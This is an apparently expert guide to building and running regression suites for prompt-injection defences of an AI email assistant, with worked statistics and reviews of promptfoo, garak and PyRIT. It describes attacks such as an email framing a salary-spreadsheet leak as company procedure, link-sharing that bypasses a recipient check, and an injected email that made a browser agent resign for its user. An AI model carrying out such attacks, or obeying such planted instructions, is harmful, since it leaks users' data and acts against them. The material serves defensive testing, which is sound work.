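An attacker model now writes 40 variants. Some reword or translate the claim, while others move it into an attachment or ask for a different file. Each variant has to work against the unrepaired assistant before it joins the suite, because an email that never worked would make any fix look effective. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) apply this rule in *CoDeL* to LatentDojo, their set of 132 attack scenarios built on AgentDojo tasks. They replay every attack before including it and discard those whose injected text never reached the agent. They also discard attacks that achieved their goal without the expected tool call. That makes sense for a benchmark, but an operator should keep such attacks, since a spreadsheet sent by an unexpected route has still been leaked. In the example, 28 of the 40 variants work.

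Finally, the engineer adds two harmless twins, both using the finance department's reminder about sending files to the auditors. In one, the user asks for a summary of the reminder, and in the other, the user asks the assistant to send the file as the reminder describes. LatentDojo has 18 clean scenarios for its 132 attacks. That is enough to reveal a general loss of usefulness, but it leaves most attacks without a close counterpart. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI tools in software build pipelines, uses five harmless code-review tasks for nine attacks.

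### A fix that only matches the wording

Suppose the engineer considers three fixes. The first deletes any passage containing a distinctive phrase from the email. The second lowers the classifier's threshold so that it blocks more. The third tightens the recipient check so that it refuses any address found only in the text of a message.

| Test | Before | Phrase rule | Lower threshold | Stricter recipient check |
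|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored email, successes in 20 runs | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variants that work, of 28 | 28 | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Twin: user asks for a summary | completed | completed | blocked | completed |
| Twin: user asks the assistant to send the file | completed | completed | blocked | blocked |

All three fixes would pass a suite that held only the original email. The variants show that the phrase rule is too narrow, since 25 of them don't contain the phrase. The twins show that the lower threshold blocks the finance department as well as the attacker. The recipient check does best, but it also refuses a transfer that the user wanted, so the assistant might ask the user to confirm the address in such cases. The check also leaves the sanitiser as weak as before, so the variants still reach the model, and the model still tries to send the file.

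Published defences show a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand, keeping the attacker's goal, the insertion point and the target tool. The rewrites present the harmful step as part of an ordinary workflow and place it after several legitimate steps. Successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against the trained model Meta-SecAlign, from 7 to 16 against the classifier PIGuard, and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, another guardrail. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and delaying the harmful step makes their rewrites a harder test than paraphrases would be. But an attacker can do the same, and on the original 48 attacks alone, TSGuard would have looked nearly as good as Meta-SecAlign.

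Tensor Trust offers some evidence about fixes that people make after a real defeat. Players who returned within a week of a break-in changed their defence in 78% of cases. Attacks from the same group of near-copies then succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often against them, after adjusting for the attacks' success against other players. The repairs clearly helped, but because the attacks were near-copies, Chen and colleagues' test was closer to replaying the stored email than to trying variants of it. A rule that blocks specific phrases could have produced the same drop.

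Once a fix passes the tests for its own attack family, the program reruns the whole suite. If an engineer adjusts a rewriter to preserve company procedures, for instance, it might also preserve requests inside quoted replies, reopening a weakness that the operator thought was closed.

### What the record contains

A stored attack is of little use if nobody can tell what it was tested against. This is a possible record for the email, without the attack text itself:

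| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | User asks for a summary of unread mail; the dummy file store holds a salary spreadsheet |
| Attack text | Raw email and shortened version, both with restricted access |
| Place of insertion | Body of one email among harmless ones |
| Attacker's goal | Get the spreadsheet to an outside address |
| Success check | Planted string found in anything that leaves the assistant, with the version of the check |
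| Versions | Normaliser, classifier and threshold, rewriter, recipient check, agent's model, system prompt, tool definitions |
| Runs and successes | 13 of 20 before the fix, 0 of 20 after it, each with its date |
| Furthest stage | Before: file sent. After: model tried to send, recipient check refused |
| Family | Obligation presented as background information |
| Linked cases | 28 variants, two harmless twins |
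| Status | Open, fixed, reopened or retired |

LatentDojo's records have eleven fields and hold much of the same information. They also store the harmless tool output that the attack replaces, which makes it easy to run the same task with and without the attack. They include a note on why the attack is convincing, which no model sees during a test. They have no fields for versions or repeated runs, which an operator needs when tracking one changing system but a benchmark comparing many defences can omit.

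The model's version is the hardest detail to record exactly. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a provider's new release can change how a product behaves without any visible change to its own code. The record should therefore give the provider's exact version label, or at least the date of the run if the provider offers only a general name. Each test adds a new line to the record, because overwriting "13 of 20" with "0 of 20" would erase the evidence that the attack worked.

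The attack text itself needs protection. Tensor Trust showed players the full text of every attack on their account so that they could repair their defences. Within a week, players had reused against someone else 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. This shows how readily people reuse a working attack when they can copy it, although the rates don't carry over to a company's engineers, because attacking other players was the point of the game. Chen and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that security tools should describe the technique without showing the full text. In the email assistant's suite, an engineer could normally see the attack's family, the furthest stage it reached and a description, while only the test program opens the email.

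### Fresh search and held-out attacks

Running the stored email and its 28 variants against the agent shows whether an old weakness has returned and whether a fix covers more than one wording. Once an engineer has adjusted the fix to stop the variants that got past it, those variants are known attacks too, so testing the next repair requires new ones.

Neither set can reveal a technique that nobody has stored, so finding new ones takes a fresh search. After the stricter recipient check is added, the attacker model searches again and finds that the assistant will share the spreadsheet through a link, which has no recipient to check. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most tests of defences use a fixed list of known attacks. Its own attacker revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups,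 it eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked replies before the user received them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easier to build when the secret is a known string than when the task is to decide which of a user's files may leave the company.

The held-out set measures the defence with attacks that nobody has used to tune it. If one of these attacks works on the assistant in production, a small operator can't leave the vulnerability unfixed just to keep the attack in the held-out set. The operator has to move it to the known attacks and replace it. A good replacement comes from an attack family or entry point that the engineers haven't worked on yet.

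The held-out score also depends on how the operator divides the attacks. If a program assigns the 28 variants at random, most to training and the rest to the held-out set, a classifier that has memorised the claim about company procedure will recognise it in both, and the score would measure how well it remembers one family. Keeping each family entirely in one set avoids this, as long as somebody has labelled the families correctly.

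### How OpenAI divided GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI had far more attacks when it trained GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues took a set of attacks from GPT-Red, ran each one several times against a defender model, and ranked them by success rate. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. Every attack in the evaluation was therefore stronger than those the model had trained on from that set, which a random split would not have ensured.

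The drawback is that the model is never trained on the strongest attacks in the set. OpenAI can accept this because GPT-Red can always generate more. The operator of the email assistant has a few dozen working attacks, so doing the same would leave its worst vulnerabilities unfixed. It should fix those first.

Both halves came from the same attacker and the same kinds of task, so a model could still do well by learning patterns specific to that setting. Wallace and colleagues therefore also held out one dataset in each broad area, such as web search or function calling, and excluded all agentic coding from this training. The held-out datasets test whether resistance carries over to new tasks of a familiar kind, and the held-out area is a stronger test because the tools, the files and the places where an attacker can write all change. The email assistant's operator could do something similar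 by never tuning on attacks that arrive in calendar invitations.

Across these held-out attacks, datasets and areas, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% during training and reached 89% at best. Some of the remaining failures come from mislabelled and ambiguous cases, which keep any model from a perfect score. Even so, these results are much worse than those in the replica of the public challenge, where under 4% of attacks succeeded. Part of the difference must come from how the attacks were selected, since one of the held-out sets contains only attacks that had already proved strong. Anyone who compares two published robustness figures needs to know how the developer chose the attacks.

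GPT-Red wrote the attacks for both training and evaluation, even when an area was held out. The human attacks from the 2025 challenge are a partial check on this, though people wrote them for older models.

Wallace and colleagues also group their stored attacks by family. One family consists of text that imitates the model's own reasoning, gathered from an attacker that specialised in it. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports no loss on tests for excessive refusals and general ability, so GPT-5.6 apparently didn't improve by refusing legitimate work. A regression suite should show this kind of improvement after a successful repair. The improvement is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because an early version of GPT-Red discovered this family and OpenAI has since used GPT-Red's attacks in training.

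### The Atlas and Workspace programmes

In OpenAI's work on its browser agent, Atlas, one discovered attack led to several fixes. The company used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, which tested each draft attack in a simulator that returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. One resulting attack was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

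OpenAI responded to this new class of attacks by training a new version of the agent's model, prioritizing attacks that still worked. It released this version to all Atlas users in December 2025. The company also uses transcripts of successful attacks to find weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring or in the model's safety instructions. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same process.

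OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, and it doesn't describe a set of older attacks that each new version must resist. Such a set is particularly useful with this kind of training, because a model trained mainly on its current failures gets little training on the attacks it used to stop. Only rerunning those attacks can show whether it still stops them.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google keeps a single catalogue of attacks for Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. New entries come from human testers, automated testing, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting weaknesses, and attacks published elsewhere. Google's staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, classify it by technique and impact, and give it an owner. Because it draws on all these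 sources, the catalogue includes attacks that Google's own attacker models might never have written.

A system called Simula then generates variants, which Google divides into training and validation sets. Gavish doesn't say whether variants of one attack can end up in both. If they can, the validation results will look better than they should.

Google can block an urgent threat quickly with a configuration change, such as a rule that matches a text pattern, and retrain its classifiers on variants of the attack later. A fix that matches only the wording makes sense as a temporary measure of this kind. The phrase rule could protect the email assistant overnight, as long as the record's status stays "open" until the variants fail too.

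Google measures a repair by running simulated attacks against the whole product with the new defence switched on and again with it switched off. The comparison shows which attacks the new defence stops that the other layers would not. Without it, a new classifier in the example could appear to stop all 28 variants when the recipient check was stopping them. Gavish reports that the programme sped up the generation of synthetic data by 75% and reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but gives no figure for the reduction.

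### An attack library that grows

Published research is an obvious source of ideas for new attacks. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates the use of this source for chatbot jailbreaks. One agent searches for recent papers, picks promising attacks, combines some of their ideas, and writes code for the results. It tries each new attack on part of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and revises the code if fewer than 30% of the attempts succeed. Attacks that pass are added to the attack library.

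The library began with four attacks designed by people and gained eight more. AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of the test requests against Llama-3.1-70B with all twelve attacks, and on 75% with only the original four. The gain was modest, and the target was a plain chatbot with no tools. Against the email assistant, a 30% threshold would discard attacks that work once in a hundred attempts, so it would be better to try new attacks on a copy of the assistant without its defences.

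A second agent chooses which attacks to use, drawing on a memory with three parts. The first stores earlier test cases and the attacks chosen for them. The second keeps running statistics on each attack, including its success rate, the resources it takes and how often the agent has used it. The third tracks what the agent has already tried on the current case. For a new case, the agent looks up similar old ones and what worked on them. It can also start with the memory from an earlier session, so one night's search can build on the previous night's without any training.

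This memory serves the attacker and is not a regression suite. Zhou and colleagues replace test prompts that keep failing, because a search should try prompts that might succeed. The search in *CoDeL* likewise puts less and less effort into approaches that the defender has learned to reject. A regression suite must instead keep the attacks that fail, because it exists to check that they still do.

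The two stores can share attacks, but the held-out set must stay out of the attacker's memory. Otherwise the search will produce variants of held-out attacks, and engineers will tune the defence against them without knowing it. Running part of the fresh search with an empty memory also helps, because a record of past successes biases the attacker towards familiar techniques.

### Keeping the suite useful

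An automated attacker that has found one weakness can easily produce hundreds of emails that exploit it. Suppose 300 of 500 stored attacks are near-copies of one email and all 500 work. Fixing that one weakness would cut the suite's attack success rate from 100% to 40%, although the assistant might still be open to dozens of other techniques. The operator can keep a few examples from each group of near-copies and report results by group.

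Removing duplicates by text alone, however, would discard useful attacks. Chen and colleagues ignored capitals and extra spaces when they compared attacks, which suited their study of copying between players. In a test of a sanitiser, those details can determine whether an attack works. When Shi and colleagues randomly changed capitals and dropped vowels, one injection succeeded eight times as often. Two emails with nearly the same words should both stay in the suite if one tests the normaliser and the other tests the rewriter.

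Some tests stop working without anyone noticing, for example when the operator replaces the assistant's file-search tool but the dummy file store works only with the old one. Every attack then fails because the test is broken, so each rerun should confirm that the injected text reached the sanitiser and that the assistant can still send the file when the user asks. The engineer should adapt the test if the new tool allows the same harm. If the harm is no longer possible, the engineer can retire the test but keep the record in case the old tool comes back.

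Months of failure are not reason enough to retire an attack. In the *GitInject* tests, the newest models from two providers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted instructions planted in configuration files, while older models from the same providers followed them. *GitInject* warns that its results have a "shelf life" and that two such attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. The comparison also doesn't show why the newer models resisted. Still, an operator who switched to an older model to save money could immediately reopen the weakness. In a larger test, Wallace and colleagues replayed stored GPT-Red attacks on several versions of GPT and found that they succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier ones.

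Moving to a newer model can also bring back an old weakness. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, forged authority worked on Gemini but never on Opus. If the email assistant had run on Opus for a year, its stored forged-authority attacks would have failed every night, and an engineer tidying up the suite might have deleted them just before a move to Gemini. Storing an old attack takes almost no space, so the operator can keep it, run it less often, and rerun the full collection whenever the model changes.

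## Scheduling the runs and reading changes in the results

How often the operator should run its tests depends on what each run can find and how long people can wait for the answer. Suppose the email assistant's regression suite has grown to 200 attacks in 40 families, with 80 harmless twins. A workable timetable could look like this, where one run means that the assistant handles one test email once:

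| When | What runs | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Every change an engineer proposes | One attack from each family, three times; 20 twins, once | 140 runs |
| Every night | All 200 attacks, five times; all twins, twice; ten borderline attacks without the sanitiser, 20 times | 1,360 runs |
| Every week | Fresh search by two attacker models, each with 100 attempts in each of 20 scenarios | 4,000 runs |
| Before a new model, tool or system prompt goes live, or after signs that the provider changed the model | All attacks, ten times, and all twins, five times, on the old and the new version; then a fresh search on the new one | 8,800 runs |

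The short replay catches obvious mistakes while the engineer still has the change in mind. Its three runs are enough to detect attacks that usually work. An attack that works as often as the company-procedure email did before the repair (13 successes in 20) has a 96% chance of working at least once in three runs. For an attack that works 30% of the time, the chance is only 66%. The nightly replay raises it to 83%, and two nights together raise it to 97%.

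The nightly replay is also meant to catch changes that nobody at the company made, such as a provider's silent update of a hosted model. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, part of the documentation for an open-source testing tool, recommends a similar schedule, with stored tests run daily and new ones generated weekly or monthly. Generating new tests every night would add variation that could hide a change in the target or be mistaken for one.

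The ten borderline attacks are meant to detect a silent update by the provider. The engineer sends them to the agent's model without the sanitiser and chooses ones that work about half the time, since an attack that always fails may keep failing even after a large change in the model. With 200 runs a night, a shift in the success rate from 50% to 64% has about an 80% chance of being detected. If a shift appears on a night when the operator changed nothing, a silent update is the most likely cause, and the engineer should do the extra run. Using a dated model version, where the provider offers one, makes silent updates less likely.

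The fresh search runs weekly mainly because someone has to read what it finds. At the 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt measured for AUTOPI, 4,000 attempts take about 40 minutes with a mid-sized local model. An operator with more reviewers could search every night. The number of attempts per scenario should stay the same from week to week, because more attempts break more scenarios even if nothing else changes.

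The extra run compares the old and new versions. It includes a fresh search for attacks because those found on one model often fail on another. Shi and colleagues go further and run their attack suite continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. After a silent update, the old version may no longer exist, in which case the operator can compare the new results only with records from earlier nights.

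### Why one run proves little

If an attack works with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of seeing it work at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An attack that works 30% of the time therefore goes unnoticed in a single run 70% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the operator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.7} \approx 8.4,$$

which means nine runs.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has a $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives the example of an attack with a 1% success rate, repeated 392 times, which one tester could report as 1% and another as 98%. According to the article, a published ASR can shift by 50 percentage points or more depending on what counts as an attempt, what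 counts as a success and which prompts are tested.

A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If no attack works in $n$ independent trials, the upper 95% bound on the true success rate is the value of $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 trials the bound is 0.99%. With the 20 runs that followed the fix to the company-procedure email, it is 14%, so the engineer's "0 of 20" can't rule out an attack that still works one time in ten. The 13 successes in 20 before the fix are also an imprecise measure, with a 95% Wilson interval from 43% to 82%. The fix clearly made the attack less successful, but a serious weakness should be tested with a few hundred runs before anyone records it as fixed.

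### How many runs it takes to see a change

Comparing two versions takes more runs than measuring one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two success rates. The number of independent trials needed for each version is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. To tell 2% from 4%, the operator needs

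$$\frac{7.85\times(0.0196+0.0384)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

trials per version. A jump from 2% to 10% takes only about 135. The nightly replay is therefore good at finding large regressions and bad at finding small ones, even when a small one doubles the risk.

Frequent testing creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, whether the operator runs one comparison a night for 20 nights or all 20 in one night. If the operator tested all 40 attack families separately every night, the chance would be 87% each night, and engineers would soon stop reading the alerts.

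One remedy is a stricter threshold. Setting each of the 20 tests at 0.25% lowers the overall false-alarm rate to about 5%, but telling 2% from 4% then takes roughly 2,170 trials per version. Rerunning only the tests that raised an alarm, and acting if the second result agrees, usually takes fewer trials. Two independent tests at 5% both raise a false alarm 0.25% of the time, so the overall rate is the same. A real change with an 80% chance of detection in each test has only a 64% chance of being detected in both, but a lasting change can still be detected the next night.

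If the operator compares each night's result only with the previous night's, the attack success rate can rise slowly for months without triggering an alarm. The operator should also compare each result with a fixed baseline, such as the result for the last release that people reviewed in full.

### Comparing the same attacks on both versions

The operator can get more out of the same number of runs by sending identical attacks to both versions and looking at the ones whose outcome changed. Suppose 200 unrelated attacks run once on each version, with these results:

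| | Works on the new version | Fails on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the old version | 17 | 3 |
| Fails on the old version | 15 | 165 |

The success rate rose from 10% to 16%. If the two versions had faced separate samples of attacks, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But 182 of the attacks had the same outcome on both versions and reveal nothing about which is weaker. Among the other 18, each change would be equally likely to go either way if the versions were equally robust. With $b=15$ attacks that work only on the new version and $c=3$ that work only on the old one, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

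$$2\sum_{i=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c} = \frac{2\times 988}{2^{18}} \approx 0.75\%.$$

This is McNemar's test. It remains valid when attacks succeed partly at random, because a fluke is equally likely on either version. It assumes that the attacks are unrelated, but in a real suite many of them aren't.

Suppose all 15 newly successful attacks were rewordings of the company-procedure email. The operator would have learned that one weakness had reopened, which is important, but not that the assistant had become weaker in general. The 15 successes would not be independent evidence of a general decline, because they all exploit the same weakness. To test fairly for a general decline, the operator can calculate the change in success rate for each family of attacks, then repeatedly swap the old and new labels of whole families at random. If these swaps often produce an average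 change as large as the observed one, the observed change may be due to chance.

Rewordings also weaken the reassurance from a run of failures. Take 300 failed attempts that consist of 30 rewordings in each of ten families. If all the rewordings in a family work or fail together, the operator really has ten trials, and the upper bound on the share of families that would work is 26% rather than 1%. For cases in between, a common approximation for the number of independent trials is

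$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of attacks per family and $\rho$ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With $\rho = 0.1$ the 300 attempts are worth about 77 and the bound is about 4%. With $\rho = 0.5$ they are worth 19 and the bound is about 14%. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from a night on which everything failed, so the operator has to take it from earlier results or from tests on a copy of the assistant without its defences.

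Whether repeated runs count as independent depends on the question. If each run starts afresh, 20 runs of a borderline attack email count as 20 independent trials when testing whether that email succeeds more often than it did yesterday. They provide hardly any evidence about whether a different email would succeed.

Each attempt in an adaptive search depends on the previous ones, so it makes sense to count each scenario, rather than each attempt, as one trial. The weekly search therefore has only 20 trials per attacker model. If it breaks four of the 20 scenarios, the 95% interval for the share it would break among similar scenarios runs from 8% to 42%, and a rise to seven the following week could easily be chance. The weekly search is meant to find new attacks, and its success rate is useful only after the operator pools results over many scenarios.

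### A weaker defence or a stronger attacker

Even a rise in attack success rate too large to be chance has more than one possible cause. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger, because some compare unlike things and others rest on poor measurements. The same problem arises within one company if the attacker model improves while engineers are changing the sanitiser.

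For this reason, the weekly search uses two attacker models. The fixed attacker keeps the same weights, prompt, sampling settings, feedback and number of attempts, and starts each search with an empty memory. The operator improves the other attacker with newer models, newly published techniques and a record of what has worked before. The fixed attacker should be an open-weight model on the operator's own machines, because a provider can change a hosted attacker without telling the operator, just as it can change a hosted target. The judge that guides the fixed attacker must stay fixed too.

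If both attackers start to succeed more often, the defence has probably become weaker. If only the improving one does, the likely explanation is that it has learned something, but a recent change could also have opened a weakness that the fixed attacker isn't able to find. Running the new attacker against the old defence settles the question. Let $S(a,d)$ be the share of scenarios that attacker $a$ breaks against defence $d$. The total change then splits into two parts:

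$$S(a_2,d_2)-S(a_1,d_1) = \underbrace{S(a_2,d_2)-S(a_2,d_1)}_{\text{change in the defence}} + \underbrace{S(a_2,d_1)-S(a_1,d_1)}_{\text{change in the attacker}}.$$

Suppose the improving attacker broke 10% of scenarios against the March assistant in March and 25% against the June assistant in June, and the June attacker breaks 22% against the March assistant. The better attacker then accounts for 12 of the 15 percentage points, and the changes to the assistant account for three. Most of the weaknesses the June attacker exploited already existed in March, so undoing the recent changes would help very little. This calculation requires a March assistant that still runs, which is a good reason to archive every release. It also requires enough scenarios, because a three-point difference in a small test could easily be due to chance.

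A steady or falling success rate for the fixed attacker is only mildly reassuring, because engineers keep repairing what it finds and the defence becomes tuned to that one attacker. Gemini 2.5 similarly resisted most old injections but not those found by a new search. The fixed attacker is useful for comparing versions, while the improving one gives a better idea of what a determined outsider might manage.

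### When to block a release

The operator should write its rules before seeing any results, or people will be tempted to explain away an inconvenient one. These would suit the email assistant:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A stored attack with the status "fixed" gets the planted secret out | Block |
| Harmless twins that used to work now fail, and a second run confirms it | Block |
| The isolation check fails, or fewer than 95% of the planned runs finish | Block until a complete run exists |
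| Successes rise in a comparison of the same attacks on both versions | Alert; block if a second run agrees |
| A fresh search finds a new attack that leaks the secret | Alert; block if the live version resists it |
| More attacks reach the model or sway it, but a later layer stops them all | Alert |
| The borderline attacks shift, or the success rate drops sharply, with no known cause | Alert and start the extra run |
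| The rate moves within its usual range | Record |

Once a program has confirmed a leak, no significance test is needed to show that the leak is possible. Statistics are needed only to decide whether the new version made it more likely. If a newly discovered attack works just as well on the live version, the urgent job is to fix that version, because holding back the release protects nobody and may delay other repairs.

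A single percentage for the whole suite is a poor basis for blocking a release. Promptfoo gives an example script that stops a deployment when the ASR exceeds 15%, and notes that the right threshold depends on the application. With 200 stored attacks, that script would allow a release even if 30 of them succeeded. By default, according to Promptfoo's *Command line*, a single failed test makes the whole evaluation fail. That would block every release while any known weakness remained open, including releases that fix something else. Basing the decision on each attack's status avoids both problems.

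The rule about unfinished runs guards against false reassurance. Promptfoo's example script divides successful attacks by completed tests, excluding errors. If a rate limit stopped 900 of 1,000 attacks and two of the remaining 100 succeeded, the script would report an ASR of 2% and approve the release. By contrast, when DefectDojo, a program that collects findings from security tools, imports results from Microsoft's testing framework PyRIT, it doesn't count an error as evidence about the target either way, and it leaves undetermined cases for a person to read.

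An alert is useful even for attacks that a later layer stopped. If the classifier starts letting through twice as many hostile emails, the assistant depends more heavily on the recipient check, and the next engineer to loosen that check may not know this.

### What promptfoo, garak and PyRIT support

Three open-source tools can do parts of this work. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* describes promptfoo, now owned by OpenAI, as suited to automatic tests of applications, Nvidia's garak as a broad vulnerability scanner, and PyRIT as a Python framework for scripting multi-turn attacks. All three can repeat tests or run on a schedule, but each has a feature that can spoil a comparison if the operator overlooks it.

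In promptfoo, the `--repeat` option sets how many times each test runs. One command reruns the stored red-team tests unchanged, which fits the nightly replay, and another generates new ones, which fits the weekly search. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* explains that the operator can also attach the exact code version to each result.

If a provider replaces the model, promptfoo's cache could hide the change from a nightly replay for two weeks. According to Promptfoo's *Caching*, the tool keeps model replies on disk for 14 days by default. Repeats within one evaluation get separate entries, so the first night's results vary as they should. But if the same evaluation runs again on a machine that still has the cache, promptfoo can return the previous night's replies. The documentation advises combining `--repeat` with `--no-cache` to get fresh replies every time.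 The operator should set the cache option explicitly, because the caching page lists the cache as on by default and the command-line page lists it as off.

Another promptfoo feature retries attacks that previously worked on the same target, which is useful for a search. Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* explains that the tool merges these attacks with new ones, removes duplicates and keeps a limited number of the most relevant. The set can therefore change between scans, so a nightly replay needs a fixed file of tests to allow the comparison of identical attacks described above.

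By default, garak requests five replies to each prompt. That is a reasonable start, but an attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 45%. Nvidia, whose NeMo Platform offers vulnerability scans with garak, suggests fewer replies for quick iteration and more for statistical confidence.

Alongside the overall ASR, garak reports hit@k, its name for ASR@k. garak's *Reporting* adopts an estimator that researchers first used for code-writing models. For a prompt with $n$ replies, of which $c$ were successful attacks, the estimate is

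$$\text{hit@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one of five attempts at a prompt succeeds, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. The program averages these estimates over all prompts. An operator can therefore estimate the result of fewer attempts from one larger run, without assuming that every prompt is equally likely to succeed.

With at least 30 results, garak also calculates 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the results and measuring how much the rate varies. It adjusts for errors in its success check if they have been measured, and otherwise assumes the check is perfect. The documentation doesn't mention keeping reworded versions of an attack together when drawing samples, so the intervals may be too narrow for a suite with many near-copies. When every attack failed, the $3/n$ rule is better than a plain bootstrap, which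 would draw only failures and give an interval of zero width.

The garak *FAQ* calls a single test not very informative and answers "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity. The tool's relative scores need particular care in a long-running programme. garak's *Calibration* explains that these scores compare a target with a collection of recent models, and that changing the collection often makes runs hard to compare. A target that passes 90% of tests would score +1 against models with an average of 85% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If newer models averaged 94% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same unchanged target would score −1.

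Microsoft's *Scenarios* describes how PyRIT organises tests into scenarios, which are whole campaigns rather than single user requests. One scenario runs the same techniques and goals with several attacker models and reports an ASR for each, which is close to what the comparison of fixed and improving attackers requires. Its default goals are harmful requests from HarmBench, so the operator would have to supply the injected emails. Users can also label each run, for example with the version of the assistant.

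PyRIT's retry settings are for recovering from errors, not for repeating trials. The `max_retries` option restarts a campaign after an unexpected error, and a campaign restarted by hand can resume where it stopped, so an operator who wants a second measurement has to begin a new campaign. According to Microsoft, a lower-level setting resends a request after a rate limit or an empty reply, with up to ten attempts by default. If the email assistant returns nothing when its sanitiser blocks an email, PyRIT could treat the block as an error and try the attack nine more times, while the results show a single attempt.

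For fresh searches, Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* describes a mode that learns which techniques work. It tries up to three techniques per goal and stops at the first success. Four times in five it picks the technique with the best record so far, and otherwise it picks one at random. This saves money, but the techniques it tries on each goal depend on the results for earlier goals, so its success rates shouldn't be used to compare versions.

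The summary figure in that mode also needs checking. In one of Microsoft's examples, PyRIT prints an overall success rate of 46%, or 13 of 28 results. Those results include seven plain requests, 14 attempts with attack techniques, and seven summary entries, one for each goal. A successful attack therefore counts twice, as an attempt and in the summary entry. Of the 14 attack attempts, six succeeded (an ASR of 43%), and they achieved six of the seven goals within two attempts (an ASR@2 of 86%). The example comes from a development build of version 0.14, and Agent Security Index lists 1.1.0 as the current release, so Microsoft may have changed the display since. An operator can avoid the double counting by calculating both rates from the individual attempts, which PyRIT stores.

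## What self-generated attacks miss

More runs make a success rate more precise, but they can't expose a weakness if the attacker model never writes the email that would exploit it. When a week of tests on the email assistant ends without a leak, the defences may be good, but the attacker model may also have repeated itself, skipped the technique that would have worked, or been too weak for the job.

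### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often train a model to resist injections using attacks that an automated attacker has found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more attacks produce a safer model, using RL-Hammer and PISmith, the two attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 pairs from AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. Each pair combines a user task with an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

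He, Wang and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo. They used three attacks that neither copy had seen: a fixed one that forges conversation markers, the tree search TAP, and a genetic search that mutates its best attempts. The two searches had about 250 attempts per pair. The most successful attack against each copy hijacked the one trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 pairs and the one trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

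He, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with supervised training, in which the model learns to copy the actions it takes when no injection is present. They also built their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the best attack hijacked after the model was trained on each attacker's collection.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
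|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker model in three of the four cases, but two of those three gaps are only one or two tasks, and both are on Llama, where PISmith's collection was barely larger (1,783 attacks against 1,671). The evidence therefore depends mostly on the third gap, 19 tasks against 11. If those counts came from separate samples of 40 tasks, a gap that large would arise by chance 6–11% of the time, depending on the statistical test. The 40 tasks are also unusually hard, because He, Wang and colleagues picked ones in which fixed attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen model.

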